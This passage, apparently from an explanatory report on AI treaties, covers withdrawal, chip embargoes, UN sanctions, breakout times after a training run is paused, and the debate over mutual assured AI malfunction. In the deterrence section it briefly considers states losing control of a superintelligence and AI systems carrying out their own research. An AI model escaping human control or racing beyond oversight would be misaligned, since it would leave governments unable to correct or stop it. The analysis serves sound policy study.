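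Agreements that rest on a US president alone are easy to undo. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a vote in Congress, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Senate approval does not always prevent withdrawal. George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 88 votes to 2. A domestic law that carried out a treaty would last longer, because a president cannot repeal it alone.

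The standing committee of China's national legislature ratifies important treaties, and it does not defy the party leadership. Xi can therefore promise ratification with more confidence than an American president can. But foreign governments would have no independent Chinese court or parliament to rely on if he changed his mind.

### Companies and armed groups

In many countries, ratifying a treaty does not by itself oblige companies to do anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the banned acts a crime for anyone on their territory and for their citizens abroad. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but American chemical companies did not have to submit declarations until 2000, because Congress and the Commerce Department took that long to write the rules. A three-year delay would be serious for AI because the most advanced systems improve so quickly.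 Governments could shorten the delay by passing the necessary laws before the treaty takes effect.

Those laws would also need to stop people who have no business to lose by breaking them. In 1995 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. It had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its chemists had a factory that police might have searched earlier, but a group ordering a few pieces of DNA today would attract less attention.

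Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which an armed group could not easily hide. The group might rent them instead, so cloud companies would have to check their customers. Miotti fears that terrorists may eventually need far fewer chips.

Armed groups already use drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought models in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. Treaties normally have only states as members, but Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded more than 50 armed groups to sign promises not to use landmines. Some wanted recognition or hoped to govern one day, but a group with neither aim would have little reason to sign.

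### What members could do to a violator

The strongest trade penalty for breaking an AI treaty would be to cut off the supply of chips. Suppose a state with 10% of the world's compute is cut off while everyone else's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate that Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports for new chips. The state's share would fall to about 4% after one year and 2% after two. This would be a serious loss for a state competing for the lead. But if the treaty had stopped chip production for everyone, the state would lose nothing from the embargo.

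A penalty also has to take something away, and the United States has less left to threaten because it already restricts chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. The United States could offer such sales as a reward for joining a treaty and threaten to end them if China broke it. But the chips already delivered would keep working, and China could use them for a training run that the treaty prohibited.

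Nobody could apply the same pressure to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as America is. The governments that could cut off American companies also depend on American protection. China could restrict rare earth exports, as it has before, but it would still doubt that anyone would punish an American violation as firmly as a Chinese one.

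The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, unless a permanent member vetoes them. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions on North Korea in 2022. In 2024 Russia used its veto to shut down the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions. The states most able to break an AI treaty could veto sanctions against themselves.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed a veto in the UN Security Council to restore sanctions rather than block them. If a party complained that Iran was violating the agreement, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. An AI treaty could make penalties automatic in the same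 way, but each government would still have to apply them, and Iran's case shows that powerful governments may refuse.

### Three months' notice, six days of training

A state can also leave, and a notice period is meant to give the others time to react. The NPT and New START require three months' notice, the test-ban treaty requires six, and MIRI's draft treaty on AI would require twelve. Whether three months is enough depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to rebuild what it gave up.

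Suppose a treaty stops a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP when it is 80% complete, and the developer keeps the saved model and its 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their capacity, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The remaining 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take them

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.5 × 10²⁴) ≈ 6 days

| What the state still has | What it must do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| The saved model and a working data centre | Finish the run | 6 days |
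| A working data centre only | Train from the beginning | 29 days |
| Chips in storage | Install them, then train | 5 months |
| No chips and no factory | Build a factory first | More than 4 years |

The third figure is the 122 days that xAI says it took to build the first stage of its Colossus data centre, plus a month of training. The last is based on TSMC's first factory in Arizona, which started volume production more than four years after the company announced it.

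Three months' notice would give the other states a real warning if the departing state obeyed the treaty until its withdrawal took effect. But a state that restarted its chips on the day it gave notice could finish the paused run 12 weeks before that date. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT shows how little warning a notice period can give. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the decision one day before it took effect, and declared in 2003 that only that last day of notice remained.

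Physical limits protect the other members better than a longer notice period. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran put about two-thirds of its enrichment machines into storage under seal and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. An AI treaty could require members to disconnect large clusters and store the chips, and MIRI's draft would require a departing state to disable its own before leaving. Inspectors could not be sure that a developer had deleted a saved model, because a copy fits on a few storage drives.

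Breakout is even faster in biotechnology and robotics than in AI. A laboratory can regrow a bacterium from a frozen vial in days, and an army can reload its drones' software overnight. A notice period would give very little protection, so members would need vaccines, jammers and other defences ready in advance.

### Threatening to sabotage the project

Trade penalties take years to have an effect, but a forbidden training run could finish in weeks, so some strategists propose that states threaten to stop the run itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a proposal that Dan Hendrycks published earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The three called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

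They argue that states would fear a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence. A state that alone controlled one might invent new weapons so quickly that it could disarm its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too. Rivals would therefore try to wreck the project before it succeeded, and they probably could, because frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security. A government that foresaw this would not try to seize the lead.

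The attacks would escalate in stages, beginning with spying and covert interference in training. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes how they could end with strikes on data centres and the power plants that serve them. Hendrycks and Khoja offer one clear trigger, which is AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM would mean acting before the rival had attacked anyone.

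Critics at RAND doubt that the threat is believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground, and that sabotaging supply chains alone could cause months or years of delay. They may be right about today's largest sites, but their case weakens if developers learn to spread training over many small ones.

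Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from racing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. If success is worth 100 and losing the project is worth 0, racing makes sense at any chance of success. If sabotage also led to a wider conflict that left the state with −100, racing would make sense only when the chance of sabotage was below one-half. Deterrence therefore seems to need the danger of war that its opponents want to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help without stopping the race, because a state that has to protect itself against sabotage will have less to spend on research.

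The rivals would also have to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. American officials said the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed comparatively little computing power. A government could miss a breakthrough like this, or it could see a rival stockpiling chips for a new cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack for no reason. Each side might strike first because it knows such errors are possible.

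Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor information would make rivals nervous anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would help. They also reject the demand for an exact threshold, noting that the United States has never said precisely how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is weakened by the fact that an attacker knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a developer may not know that a rival considers its latest experiment intolerable.

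Speed is a harder problem. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the whole scheme depends on there being some stage of progress that rivals can both detect and interrupt in time. A treaty's cap on compute would also need such a stage, but on-site inspectors would be more likely than spies to notice it.

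Sabotage might slow AI without stopping it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if data centres became secure against hackers, governments could threaten them only with missiles, which would make every crisis more dangerous. The UN Charter also forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through AI could be an act of war, but no current rule of international law makes it one, and a treaty could not authorise attacks on a country that had never joined it.

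Mazarr proposes almost the opposite. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country lasting control. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep close watch on progress and protect their societies against misuse and accidents. They would also harden, disperse and conceal their data centres so that a first strike could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Threats of sabotage would risk war for little benefit if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, but if AI soon takes over its own development, his approach could leave a government unable to stop a rival.

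Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will push states towards inspections, which would remove the reason to attack a project by showing that it was harmless. But a register of data centres would also be a list of targets, and other countries later bombed nuclear sites that Iran had opened to inspectors. Dispersing and hiding data centres would make them safer from missiles but much harder for inspectors to find.
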